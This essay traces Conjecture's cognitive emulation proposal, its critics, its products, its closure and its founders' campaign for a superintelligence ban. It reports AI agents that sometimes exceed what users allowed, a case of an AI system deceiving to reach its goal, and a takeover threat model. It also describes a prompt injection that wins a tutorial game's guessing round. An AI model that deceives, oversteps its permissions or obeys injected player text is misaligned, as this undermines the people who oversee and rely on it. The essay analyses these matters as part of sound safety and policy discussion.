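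Christiano called this "buck-passing". Alfour argued that aligning one AI is hard because it will build or join a bigger system that is hard to align. Christiano objected that this only moves the question back a step, and that someone eventually has to identify an actual difficulty. He also asked why supervision would miss the problem, since people would be scoring plans partly on how they affected alignment. Machines might change quickly, he argued, but they would get better at handling the problem just as quickly.

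However, Christiano agreed in principle with the central point that one network with a workspace as simple as pencil and paper can do kinds of thinking that don't happen inside the network, and that it could disempower everyone without representing that fact anywhere internally. He also agreed that RLHF and interpretability do little about this risk. He was more worried about trillions of copies working in parallel than about one network alone.

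Alfour raised this objection to Christiano's approach, but it also applies to a cognitive emulation, which is itself a set of networks joined by a workspace. Conjecture's best answer is that its developers would design the workspace and the trace would record what passes through it, whereas Alfour feared a combination that grew without anyone noticing. This answer holds only while people use the system as its developers intended, so it doesn't cover AutoGPT-style loops or a user who connects several emulations and stops reading their traces.

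Leahy's description shows that keeping each part of an emulation at human level does little to guarantee safety. He told Greenberg that an emulation should let a person work like a thousand AGIs of human ability, rather than like one AGI a thousand times smarter, so a technology that the mathematician John von Neumann could not have invented would be out of reach. Earlier in the same conversation, he had said that a thousand von Neumanns without a conscience could probably destroy the world. The two statements are consistent only because an emulation is supposed to have no goals. Its safety would then depend mainly on that lack of goals and on whoever is in charge of it.

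Alfour made another remark in December that counts against the recipe. He said that people are very bad at splitting complex concepts into smaller, tractable systems unless they have plenty of quantitative feedback, and gave psychology as an example. He was thinking of concepts such as intelligence and alignment, but breaking human reasoning into primitive operations is a psychological problem too. This should work best for routine office tasks, where every step has a right answer, and worst for the open-ended research that Conjecture hoped emulations would eventually do.

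### Christiano's case against mimicry

Christiano had written about imitating people long before this, in *Against mimicry*, an essay now on Arbital, a site for explaining AI alignment. It considers a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do and does it. The attraction is that the copycat never does anything the user wouldn't do, so it won't scheme to take over the world unless the user would. Christiano dismissed the objection that people are bad at some tasks, since the AI could copy a person who already has an AI helping. He thought the serious problem was that a machine can't copy a person exactly.

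His example is a robot learning to stack blocks from a human who succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot can stack blocks only slowly, in ten seconds, but it can knock them over just as the human does. Let *q* be the probability that the robot stacks slowly, so that it knocks the pile over with probability 1 − *q*. The human never stacks slowly, so the chance that both do the same thing on a given trial is

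0.05 × (1 − *q*).

This is highest when *q* is zero, so the best mimic is a robot that fails every time. A standard measure of how far the robot's behaviour diverges from the human's leads to the same conclusion. The divergence is about 3 for the robot that always fails. The user wants a slow success, but the divergence becomes infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the human never does.

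Christiano concluded that there is no guarantee an AI will do only what a person would, and that such a guarantee is not desirable anyway. He thought the sensible fallback was to train the system to maximise a score, perhaps a rater's judgement of how well it reproduced the intended behaviour, although maximisation has its own dangers.

Although the essay was not about cognitive emulation, its argument applies to any component that learns by copying people, but not to a step written in ordinary code. The 2024 recipe seems to avoid the problem when developers generate examples with known right answers, because they can then reward a correct result however the model reached it. But that is Christiano's fallback, and it weakens the link to human thinking. A model trained on correct sums may add in a way no person would, so only the division into steps is still human-like.

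More recently, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, arguing against six published arguments that a very advanced algorithm trained to imitate people would threaten human extinction. One of the six is Christiano's, but it is separate from his argument about blocks, which is more about useless imitators than lethal ones. If Cohen and Hutter are right, their conclusion supports the simulator framing at least as much as cognitive emulation, since base models learn by imitating human text and Conjecture's complaint was that such models are opaque.

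### Who would use it?

Conjecture admitted that cognitive emulation was a slower path to AGI, and compared it to the history of chess programs. In this comparison, cognitive emulation corresponds to IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997 but depended on a great deal of specialised human work. AlphaZero was in some sense simpler, and much stronger.

Commenters doubted that such a system could catch up. One thought it resembled the AI that researchers had tried to build before deep learning, which hardly worked until they switched to Magic. Another said the project would have been far more attractive seven years earlier. Someone replied that a competitor began sequencing the human genome nearly seven years after the original project started, used a different technology, and finished at about the same time. But that competitor had found a faster method, while Conjecture was proposing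 a slower one.

A slower method might still win if governments stopped faster ones, and readers asked whether the plan depended on that. Leahy wanted governments to intervene, and he expected developers who built more reckless systems to get everyone killed if nobody restrained them. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, a critique from April 2023, also quotes an interview in which he said he would use an emulation to create enormous economic value and offer to trade with everybody, asking them in return not to build AGI. The critique describes a system that Conjecture or its allies would keep tightly locked down. The offer would work only if the emulation were worth more to customers than an AGI of their own, so the plan assumes the competitiveness that readers had questioned.

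The sharpest strategic objection was to Conjecture's turn away from its earlier work. One commenter wrote that the announcement "massively reduces my expectation for Conjecture's future value". The commenter argued that a small organisation helps most by making components that others can add to their own projects, such as Conjecture's interpretability and simulator research. Cognitive emulation, in the commenter's view, was disconnected from everyone else's work and would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Another reader replied by praising the proposal for being different. This reader argued that, since nobody knows how to solve alignment, proposals that will either do nothing or succeed spectacularly are worth having, and that most people neglect them.

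Both arguments have some force, but the sparse autoencoder report, which outsiders could rebuild and improve, favours the first. Outsiders could not do the same with cognitive emulation while its technical details were secret. Leahy's reason for the secrecy was that he expected the safeguards on any such system to be easy to remove, and that removing them would often make it more powerful, so a published design would help the people he most feared. The same reasoning would apply to any successful version, so outsiders would have to take its safety on trust.

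Conjecture thanked the three readers for their March questions and said it planned to answer them in a follow-up post within a couple of weeks. The June podcast and the July introduction answered some of them in general terms, including how the company hoped to keep Magic small, but neither describes an experiment. A reader later asked under the March post whether the answers were still coming, and nobody replied.

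## What did cognitive emulation produce, and how did Conjecture end?

In early 2023, while readers were still asking how cognitive emulation would work, Conjecture released Verbalize, a commercial transcription service for the general public. Omega, the anonymous group that assessed the company that June, thought Verbalize was easy to use but no more powerful than free models such as OpenAI's Whisper. Omega also estimated that about a third of the staff worked on products. Transcription has little to do with bounded reasoning, so Verbalize did not test cognitive emulation.

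### The June 2023 critique

Omega posted *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* on LessWrong and the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. The pair, who stayed anonymous for professional reasons, described themselves as an AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They advised people not to work at Conjecture, and funders not to fund it until it had better governance and research.

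Omega thought most of Conjecture's published research was worse than the average machine learning conference paper and at best as good as a workshop paper. Conjecture had published nothing in a peer-reviewed venue. Its posts often described isolated observations that nobody then tested in other settings, and rarely included confidence levels. Redwood Research had similar funding and had also hired mostly people new to machine learning research, but Omega found its papers more original and more rigorous.

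For this judgement Omega examined three pieces of work that it believed Conjecture's leaders were proudest of in late 2022: "Simulators", the polytope paper and the infohazard policy. Omega may have been right about the typical post, but it mentioned the sparse autoencoder report without assessing it, and that report is probably the most influential thing Conjecture's staff published.

It also made at least one plain mistake, claiming that "Simulators" ended by suggesting that a model which adopts the persona of a superintelligence would be superintelligent. Janus replied that the essay neither ends that way nor makes the claim. In the essay, the model's own power limits every character the model produces.

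Omega's argument about venture capital applied regardless of the quality of the research. Investors owned about a third of Conjecture, and as far as Omega knew, many had little interest in alignment. The founders controlled the votes, but that would be little help if the company needed another round of funding. If a product succeeded, Omega argued, a competitor could copy it and run it on a stronger model. Conjecture would then have to train an equally strong model, which would speed up the race, or rent one from a competitor, which would help pay for the race. Omega thought Conjecture would probably end up scaling its own models, but considered this danger much smaller than the one from Anthropic.

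The most serious charge was that Leahy told different people different things. Omega said that several sources who had spoken to investors or taken part in the negotiations reported that the pitch to venture capitalists focused much more on products than the pitch to effective altruist funders did. One experienced safety researcher recalled Leahy saying that he told investors the company was very interested in products, when its main focus was safety. Omega had also heard that Conjecture exaggerated its standing among safety researchers to governments. All these sources were confidential, so readers could not check their accounts.

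Readers could check one older example, Leahy's 2019 claim to have replicated GPT-2 as a student. A common measure of a language model is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. On a standard test, Leahy's model scored 43.79, while OpenAI's model of the same size scored 18.34 and even the smallest GPT-2 scored 29.41. Leahy had publicly admitted his mistakes, which included letting training and test data mix, and Omega granted that the project was impressive for an undergraduate. The 2019 error, which he corrected himself, is weak evidence about what he told investors in 2022.

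### Conjecture's reply and other readers

Omega showed Conjecture a draft and printed its reply in full. The company's leaders called the draft a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They said it criticized strategies they had already abandoned, relied on private conversations without disclosing their details, and included nothing positive about Leahy. They agreed that their research output had been weak and said they had already acknowledged this in public.

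They also alleged a breach of confidence, believing that most of the material came from the August 2022 discussions with the FTX Future Fund and its grant advisers. Omega answered that more than 90% of the post was based on public information and its own impressions, and that its claims about investors came from elsewhere. It nevertheless removed an account of one conversation and some figures about growth plans, which suggests that it had received some of the material from those discussions. It also softened the post's tone, especially about Leahy.

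Conjecture's leaders otherwise treated the critique as the product of a disagreement over strategy. They had criticised effective altruists for funding and supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought OpenAI should not have released GPT-4. They believed the leading companies were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because of investors, so anyone worried about a race should campaign for a ban. They offered a public debate, but Omega said it had no time for one. They did not answer the specific charge about what they had told investors.

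A safety researcher who had spoken to current and former staff replied that Leahy had been very direct with investors about the risk of human extinction, and that the investors he knew of were fairly sympathetic for venture capitalists. Omega said it had never denied this and was objecting to the emphasis, because investors had come away thinking that Conjecture was mainly a product company. Both accounts could be true, and stressing products to investors doesn't necessarily mean lying to them. The charge remains unproven without the names or the pitch documents.

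The same researcher objected to judging Conjecture by its average post, because some research groups pursue many long shots and expect most to fail, so their early output is weak evidence of whether a success is coming. Another researcher asked how funders were supposed to choose among groups that all said this about themselves. Omega added that the theory team at Christiano's organisation, ARC, had three people, led by someone with a long record of useful ideas, while Conjecture had about twenty people and ten million dollars. Omega's reply seems fair, although the long-shot argument held up better than Omega expected. The first researcher had already noticed independent researchers changing direction because of Conjecture's work on singular vectors and sparse coding.

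Some readers thought the remedies were absurd. Omega wanted Conjecture to adopt governance at least as strong as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and one commenter answered that just having an infohazard policy put Conjecture far ahead of both. Omega pointed out that the policy had no legal force and Leahy or a majority of the owners could cancel it. A researcher at an academic safety centre defended Leahy's expertise, based on his talks and interviews, and thought only about ten people in the field were clearly more expert.

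The critique was better received on the EA Forum, where it had a net score of 154 from 136 votes, than on LessWrong, where it had 24 from 105.

### Customers without names

In *2 Years*, a post for Conjecture's second anniversary, Leahy (2024) wrote that the company was now "all in on CoEm" and already working with its first enterprise customers. It had grown from seven people to twenty. He said that some business partners needed the strongest possible guarantees of reliability, and that Conjecture wanted a few more such partners.

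He named no customer, described no finished system and gave no measurements to support the claim that its components worked with perfect accuracy. He said the company had built state-of-the-art language models, but not which models or by what standard. Conjecture's product page, *Tactics*, offers custom systems to "select enterprise partners" and doesn't identify them either. Customers often insist on confidentiality, so the lack of detail doesn't mean that the work was poor, but it does mean that only the customers could judge it.

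### The roadmap of December 2024

Ten months later, founders Leahy and Alfour (2024) published a much longer account of their plans, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. They proposed treating AI as a branch of software engineering. They used "cognitive software" to mean programs that do the sort of job a manager could describe on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern.

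Leahy and Alfour mainly argued that more data and computing power can make a neural network more capable without its developers understanding it any better. In most engineering, people can't go far beyond what they understand, because things break. For example, programmers who keep adding to a badly organised program eventually can't change it at all. Leahy and Alfour feared that without this limit, nothing would stop neural networks from spreading before anyone knew what they might do.

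They thought testing couldn't make up for this. They cited a former employee's description of Oracle's database, which has millions of lines of code, thousands of interacting settings and a set of tests that takes days to run after each small change. Oracle's engineers can test one part of the program by itself, while developers of a neural network mostly test the whole network, and fixing one weakness may cause another.

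The plan had five phases, and Leahy and Alfour warned that work on them would overlap.

| Phase | Aim | State in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | Run small programs that call language models, without each developer having to set up servers, databases and logins | Tactics, a web platform open to outside testers |
| 2. Language | Design a programming language around language models | CTAC, an early proof of concept that people could try on Tactics |
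| 3. Horizontal scaling | Combine many components of similar difficulty without losing track of them | Some in-house debugging tools, not ready for release |
| 4. Vertical scaling | Teach a model harder skills while knowing exactly what it has learned | Internal research on fine-tuning |
| 5. Cognitive emulation | Write programs that follow human reasoning all the way to difficult problems | Some research, nothing released |

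Conjecture had announced cognitive emulation as its main safety proposal 21 months earlier. It was now the last phase, and the founders left a full explanation of it for later.

CTAC, short for Cognitive Tactics, was inspired by a language for writing computer-checked mathematical proofs. In that language, one keyword attempts a step and, if the step fails, restores the proof to its earlier state. Programs that use language models need something similar, because a model's answer may turn out to be useless several steps later. Leahy and Alfour also had ideas for two commands that did not yet exist. One would make a system review the record of what it had just done, and the other would turn that record into a reusable program.

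Their example for the third phase was Voyager, a research system from outside the company that played Minecraft by having GPT-4 write short programs called skills, which later skills could reuse. GPT-4 never controlled the game directly, so people could read each program before it ran, pause it while it ran or study the record afterwards. Leahy and Alfour warned that a version with access to a whole computer would by default be unsafe, since nothing would limit what it might learn to do. Even in Minecraft, Voyager's library got messier as it grew. It began with sensible skills such as making a chest, but later included one for catching exactly five fish and a second version of one for mining five pieces of coal. This is a form of the problem that Alfour had raised with Christiano in 2022, and Conjecture's third phase had to solve it.

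The fourth phase was the most speculative. Developers would add one piece of knowledge to a model, find out how the model had absorbed it and what else had changed, and undo the change if they didn't like the result. Existing models already contain too much knowledge for this to give a complete picture, so Leahy and Alfour suggested an "empty language model", trained on patterns but not on facts, to which developers would add facts one at a time. It isn't clear that a model can learn patterns without facts, since it learns that countries have capitals by reading about particular capitals. Leahy and Alfour said building an empty model would cost too much, and invited readers to fund it. They claimed significant progress on teaching existing models, but published no results.

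### What outsiders could try

Outsiders could use Tactics itself, and that month Conjecture published two tutorials on building games with it. The tutorials show how Conjecture's staff divided work between a language model and ordinary code.

*Building an Infinite Craft clone with Tactics* (Alfour, 2024) describes a web game in which players combine words, such as fire and water, and try to reach "house" in as few steps as possible. A language model invents each combination. Ordinary code first checks that the player has discovered both words, so nobody can cheat by sending the model other words. The program also saves each result and reuses it, because language models are slow and expensive to call and may answer differently each time.

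Saving the result makes the game repeatable, which in a narrow sense fulfils Leahy's promise that a system able to do a task once could do it any number of times. But a bad first answer is saved along with the good ones, so the answer is consistent but not necessarily correct. The printed code also tries to save a variable that no earlier line defines, the kind of mistake that Leahy and Alfour had praised some languages' type systems for catching before a program runs.

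Edwards (2024) explained in *Build a Simple Game with Tactics!* how to make a game in which players guess an animal from a fact about it. The program calls a language model three times a round, to choose the animal, write the fact and judge the player's guess, while ordinary code keeps the score. The default model was Meta's Llama 3, which Edwards warned was "absolutely obsessed with Kangaroos", even at a setting meant to make its output more varied. He suggested asking it for a list of animals and having ordinary code pick one at random. Janus had described the same kind of repetition in an OpenAI model two years earlier.

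The animal game also has a weakness that the word game avoids. It inserts whatever the player types into the prompt that asks the model for a verdict. A player could type an instruction to answer "yes" instead of an animal's name, and might well win the point. The prompt asks the model to reply only "yes" or "no", but no code checks the player's text first. Nobody would expect a beginner's tutorial to guard against this, and the weakness is little evidence of what Conjecture built for paying customers. But it shows that dividing a task into small steps doesn't impose limits unless ordinary code also checks what goes into each step.

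Tactics let a developer switch between language models from several providers. Omega had predicted that a product company in Conjecture's position would have to either train frontier models or depend on other companies' models. By the end of 2024, Conjecture's public product depended on other companies' models.

None of Conjecture's published accounts of cognitive emulation, from the February 2023 proposal to the roadmap, gives a benchmark score, an error rate or the result of a safety test. Conjecture could have run a modest test without revealing the design by letting outsiders send a few thousand invoices or contracts to one component and count the mistakes. The public could try a programming platform and some games, but these did not test whether people could know a system's limits in advance.

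### The end

In March 2026 Leahy announced that the project was coming to an end, in an essay called "Conjecture: A Retrospective" on his personal site, Expedition to the Far Lands. He had led the company since its launch four years earlier and was moving to ControlAI, which he had been advising. This was three years after the cognitive emulation proposal and fifteen months after the roadmap, which he and Alfour had written for "2025 and beyond".

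### The bet, three years on

In July 2023 Conjecture had contrasted its plan with what it called the risky default path. On that path, a developer trains the most capable general model it can, builds agents on top of it to increase its power, and gives them tools and an open environment.

The rest of the industry took the default path, which worked much better than Conjecture's plan had assumed. Agents that run on large, generally trained models now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Errors accumulate over long tasks, but an agent can recover if it notices its mistakes and tries again. This is easier in software than in most work because a faulty program often crashes or fails a test. Conjecture had also counted on checks of this kind, but expected to need specially built components to make them useful.

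Conjecture was more accurate about agents' faults. Today's agents are still unreliable in ways that are hard to predict, and they sometimes do more than their users asked or allowed. In September 2026 Leahy said that people had observed AI models doing things they had been told not to do. Three years earlier, his company had warned that training a whole system on its results would produce goals and behaviour that nobody understood. It had also told potential customers that businesses didn't want an unpredictable mind, but this was largely wrong, because many businesses accepted the unpredictability to get the abilities.

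None of this shows that cognitive emulation would have avoided the faults. Leahy had said that its guarantees would disappear if someone put an AutoGPT-style loop around it, and most of today's agents are such loops. An emulation might have overreached less only because it was less capable.

Nathan Helm-Burger, a reader of the 2023 critique, wanted Conjecture to have more staff and money. He guessed that within about three years the leading companies would have systems too powerful to trust and would look for a way to break them into smaller, more trustworthy parts. He guessed they would then come to Conjecture to finish what it had started, but three years later the company had closed.

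Some developers are nevertheless trying something similar independently. Anthropic's *Making agentic workflows trustworthy and verifiable with a custom DSL* (2026), a talk from a developer event, describes a research assistant in which one component writes a plan in a purpose-built programming language, a second interprets the plan, and several models carry out the tasks. The language is deliberately less powerful than an ordinary one. Such languages usually leave out unlimited loops, so that people can tell before running a plan that it will finish. This resembles CTAC, though nothing suggests that the designers took the idea from Conjecture. In Conjecture's tutorials a person wrote the program and the model filled in the gaps, whereas here an AI component also writes the plan.

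## Why did Conjecture's leaders turn to policy, and what did they ask for?

Conjecture's founders set it up to do technical research. In the November 2022 retrospective, Leahy and colleagues wrote that they had been "initially dismissive that coordination was tractable" among AI developers but were now working on it directly. They had found other alignment laboratories more eager to work together than they expected, and alignment researchers had argued in good faith and changed their minds. They had also found that many people in machine learning had never heard a strong technical case for worrying about alignment, and they hoped that long conversations would persuade some of them.

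This coordination was between researchers and did not involve governments, but that changed within months. In March 2023 Leahy signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May he signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By July Andrea Miotti, who worked on policy at Conjecture, had published a list of priorities for the British government's new AI taskforce.

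### Why a safe design was not enough

A former intern wrote the fullest explanation of the strategy while working at Conjecture in the summer of 2023, and published an edited version about six months later. The intern tried to describe the leaders' reasoning in a way they would recognise, without necessarily agreeing with it, and Conjecture staff commented on a draft. The explanation is good evidence of the leaders' argument, but not of what most employees believed.

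The argument starts from the "alignment tax", the extra cost or lost performance that comes with a safer method. Most safety researchers try to keep this tax low because AI companies can choose whether to adopt their methods. If a safe system costs ten times as much to do the same work, a company that switches to it loses its customers to one that doesn't. Conjecture's leaders thought that any method with a low enough tax for companies to adopt it voluntarily might not be safe enough. They designed cognitive emulation for a world in which its developers controlled how advanced AI was built and someone could stop others from building it differently.

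Without that second condition, the design achieves little. Conjecture's leaders feared the most dangerous system that anyone, anywhere, might build, and a safe emulation in London would not protect people from an unsafe AGI in California. One reader of the intern's account asked whether a few developers who kept building black boxes would undo the plan even if nearly everyone else switched. The intern replied that the plan assumes enforcement, which makes it as much a political plan as an engineering one.

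The intern thought Conjecture's leaders saw the main obstacle as a story, spread by the AGI companies, that made the continued arrival of ever larger black boxes seem normal. Even people who feared this asked only for more safety work along the way. Conjecture wanted to show that the future could go differently, and loudly enough that others had to respond, which the intern called triggering a "narrative bifurcation". This meant treating the companies as adversaries and judging each by its actions and binding commitments rather than its staff's good intentions. By then Conjecture's leaders had largely come to agree with Ben Pace's complaint from late 2022 that Conjecture was too anxious to stay friendly.

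### MAGIC

Conjecture's most ambitious policy idea came in October 2023, when *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international facility that would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power anywhere else, and would share the facility's benefits among all member states.

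Hausenloy and colleagues suggested limiting training runs to 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Governments would require cloud-computing companies, which already track how much their customers use, to refuse larger runs. Later, governments would have to track the chips themselves, keeping a register of their locations and imposing export controls on countries that did not join. The proposal targeted computing power because it is physical and easy to detect, whereas an algorithm can fit in an email.

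Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, could do roughly 10¹⁵ such operations per second at its rated speed, so a single chip would need 10⁹ seconds, about 32 years, to reach the limit. A thousand chips would need about twelve days, or perhaps a month allowing for time spent waiting for data. Hausenloy and colleagues quoted an estimate that only about thirty organisations could gather enough chips for a state-of-the-art model, but far more could gather a thousand.

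The limit also becomes less effective over time, as researchers find ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a developer working within the limit could build what would once have taken 8 × 10²⁴ operations. To keep abilities from rising, governments would have to cut the limit to about 1.25 × 10²³. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed lowering the threshold regularly for this reason. Each cut would bring smaller companies and university laboratories under the ban.

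Inside the facility, researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them bounded and provably safe. They would move slowly to more capable models only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. The facility would have no internet connection. Scientists would work in separate compartments and could go to prison for leaks. The proposal suggested Singapore as a possible site because of its expertise and good relations with the United States and China.

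The plan's historical precedents are weaker than they look. The Montreal Protocol phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but industry already had substitutes for them. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project to show that 130,000 people can keep a secret, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Hausenloy and colleagues did not address whether any government would agree to the plan.

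### The kill switch and the burden of proof

Miotti developed the plan into a set of requests for the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) proposed making training above 10²⁴ operations illegal outside MAGIC. Between a lower "danger threshold" and that limit, a company would have to convince a regulator that a model was safe before training it. Most AI development would fall below both thresholds and face no new rules. At one point Miotti swaps the risks of setting the upper threshold too high and too low, writing that one set too low could let someone build AGI outside MAGIC. A threshold set too high could do that, while one set too low would hold up harmless projects.

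The middle tier depends on what counts as proof. Miotti took the model from nuclear power, where an American regulator requires operators to show that a reactor adds no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' cancer risk. An AI company might have to show that it knew how its system reached its conclusions, that it could keep the system from using a given fact, and that breaking the system's safeguards would cost more than $100,000. Miotti admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide such evidence, so the middle tier would have been a ban as well until somebody did.

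Regulators would also need a "kill switch" to quickly halt a training run or withdraw a model from use, and they would practise using it. In one suggested drill, the government would have OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

Miotti's strongest argument was against the companies' preferred alternative. Anthropic had just published a responsible scaling policy, a voluntary plan under which a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards when it finds them. Miotti objected that such a plan presumes a model is safe until a test finds otherwise and leaves the company to judge its own compliance. He also objected that the policy allowed a company to set its promises aside if it thought a competitor was being reckless. The tests also require a complete list of dangerous abilities, and people keep finding new abilities in models that millions already use. Eight months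 earlier, Conjecture had given the same reason for cognitive emulation.

### Bletchley Park

Leahy warned before the summit that it might achieve very little, but he took part. He argued that if people build systems more capable than themselves at everything from business to politics and cannot control them, "then the future belongs to them, not us". At the time, he was working with ControlAI to press governments for a pause on AGI.

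Before the summit, Miotti had said it would be adequate if participants accepted that continued development posed an extinction risk and agreed in principle to limit it. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. It did not mention extinction or limit the size of any model, so by Miotti's standard the summit failed. He had also hoped that most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within twelve months, and none did. Still, most earlier efforts had not got the United States and China to sign any joint text on the danger.

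### Two documents in 2024

In October 2024, "A Narrow Path", by Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, proposed three phases in place of the single facility. Governments would first prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years, then create international institutions strong enough to keep rivalry between states from breaking the ban, and only then try to develop powerful AI that people control. In the first phase they would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems able to break out of their environment, and systems whose limits nobody can state in advance. The last prohibition would have made Conjecture's idea of a bounded system a legal requirement.

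Leahy, Alfour, Miotti, Adam Shimi and Chris Scammell, a former Conjecture manager, published "The Compendium" the same month. They wanted to gather the arguments behind their view of the AGI race for readers with no technical background and explain what people could do about it. The goal was to get citizens to act, whereas Shimi's Refine incubator had tried two years earlier to produce new alignment researchers.

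### ControlAI

Miotti founded ControlAI in 2023 while still at Conjecture, and *Taking control* lists both organisations as his employers. ControlAI is a nonprofit, so it does not face the pressure that Conjecture faced from investors and customers. It does no technical research.

ControlAI began its current campaign in late 2024 by contacting every British lawmaker, unsolicited. Staff meet lawmakers, explain why superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask them to sign a statement. ControlAI (2026) reported that, with fewer than fifteen staff, it had won the support of about half the British lawmakers it briefed. The latest count on its site *Superintelligent AI* is more than 400 lawmakers briefed in four countries, with more than 125 in Britain and 30 in Canada supporting the campaign.

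*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation on the EA Forum, called the British campaign one of the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent political history. It credited about three full-time advisers with 125 signatures in sixteen months, two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment to a government bill. These are real achievements for a group that started with no contacts, but the evaluation counts signatures and debates, and no government had changed its policy. Fewer than one in ten of the more than 1,400 members of the two Houses had signed. The statement is also much easier to sign than a ban would be, since, according to the evaluation, it recognises the extinction risk and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

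In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill for the ban in Parliament, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, it would create criminal offences for developing superintelligent AI, restrict the steps that lead to it, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Private members' bills like this one rarely become law without government support.

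Leahy is ControlAI's US director. ControlAI says it has given over 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025, and has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials. It declines to support a moratorium on new data centres, because that would not address extinction risk. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from Rep. Lieu's office, names ControlAI as a backer of the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the federal government intervene quickly when an AI system behaves dangerously. Miotti had asked for much the same power in 2023.

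Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further on 23 September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the first American bill to propose such a ban. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules, and some violations would carry prison terms of up to twenty years. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Congress with a Republican majority. In 2023, Conjecture's leaders had wanted to make a ban something that politicians could discuss, and by 2026 they had helped do that. It is hard to tell how much they contributed, since AI also became far more capable in those years.

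### Can anyone enforce a ban?

Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* gives critics' usual reasons for opposing a ban. It argues that superintelligence is a growing body of knowledge, so inspectors would have no single product to find. It also argues that no country can police research worldwide, and one that tried would give up its lead to China, which would be "unilateral disarmament".

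ControlAI answers that governments already restrict dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons, with inspections, sanctions and shared monitoring. It wants a coalition of countries that see superintelligence as a threat to their own security, so that each has a selfish reason to enforce the ban. This answer is strongest on chips. Knowledge spreads easily, but a large training run needs a lot of electricity and thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make.

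The nuclear comparison also weakens ControlAI's case. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the rules, but most people still consider those rules a success, because a world with nine nuclear powers is safer than one with forty. ControlAI cannot accept partial success, because it says superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so an agreement that held in all but one country would have failed. Its campaigners can reply that a delay of ten or twenty years is worth having even if the ban eventually breaks down. That is persuasive, but it supports slowing the race, not the permanent prohibition they ask for.

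Nobody has settled what the ban would cover. ControlAI describes superintelligent AI as more powerful than any individual, company or nation. The British bill covers systems that can damage national security because they can get round or neutralise the authorities. According to the summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the American bill covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that a developer could easily modify to do so. A court might decide that some existing models already meet the American definition, but nobody could be sure a system met ControlAI's until it was too late to stop it. The British wording probably comes closest to what the campaigners fear, but a prosecutor would have to prove that a system had an ability it may never have used.

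### What about rivals, and credibility?

The direct answer to the complaint about China is that ControlAI wants the prohibition to cover every country, including China. But Miotti's 2023 timetable began with one country, the United States or Britain, imposing a national limit and then drafting a treaty for the others. The American bill follows a similar order. The first country would therefore stop some time before the others, and would rely on its lead and on chip export controls to make them follow. How dangerous that period would be depends on how far ahead the first country is and how long the talks take, and the campaigners don't estimate either.

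Some of the campaigners' sharpest critics share their fears. One reader of the intern's account argued that Conjecture's pessimism about ordinary safety methods was a minority view even among safety researchers, and that a minority should not act alone when most reasonable people think the action could go badly wrong. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a harmful action as good, and any of them can carry it out alone, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The reader's example was a Conjecture-affiliated group's advertising campaign against safety efforts it considered too timid. The reader expected this approach to become much riskier as conflict over AI grew.

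The curse applies better to tone than to laws. A single loud group can make everyone with similar worries look extreme, but no group can pass a law alone, and a parliament can reject the idea first. Another reader warned that habitual hostility could isolate Conjecture until people stopped listening, and could weaken its reasoning.

Leahy and Alfour had already answered in a joint essay. They had met many people who privately thought it would be best if progress towards AGI stopped, but who publicly asked only for what seemed achievable, so that others would take them seriously. Leahy and Alfour considered this a kind of lying. They also thought it self-defeating, because politicians can't take a danger seriously if the experts who believe in it won't mention it. ControlAI's record in Britain is some evidence for their view, as talking plainly about extinction does not seem to have lost it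 much access to lawmakers there. But the lawmakers who agreed to meet may have been the most receptive, and signing a statement commits them to little.

The critics were more clearly right about testing. According to the intern, Conjecture distrusted organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, because their work might make a reckless path look safe enough. A reader objected that test results would be the main evidence for any pause. In 2026, financial regulators around the world issued warnings about the most advanced models. Pinsent Masons reported that the warnings followed disclosures by AI companies and by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In one case, an AI system had used deception to reach its goal. This kind of testing has probably helped the campaign for a ban, which Conjecture's leaders thought it would weaken.

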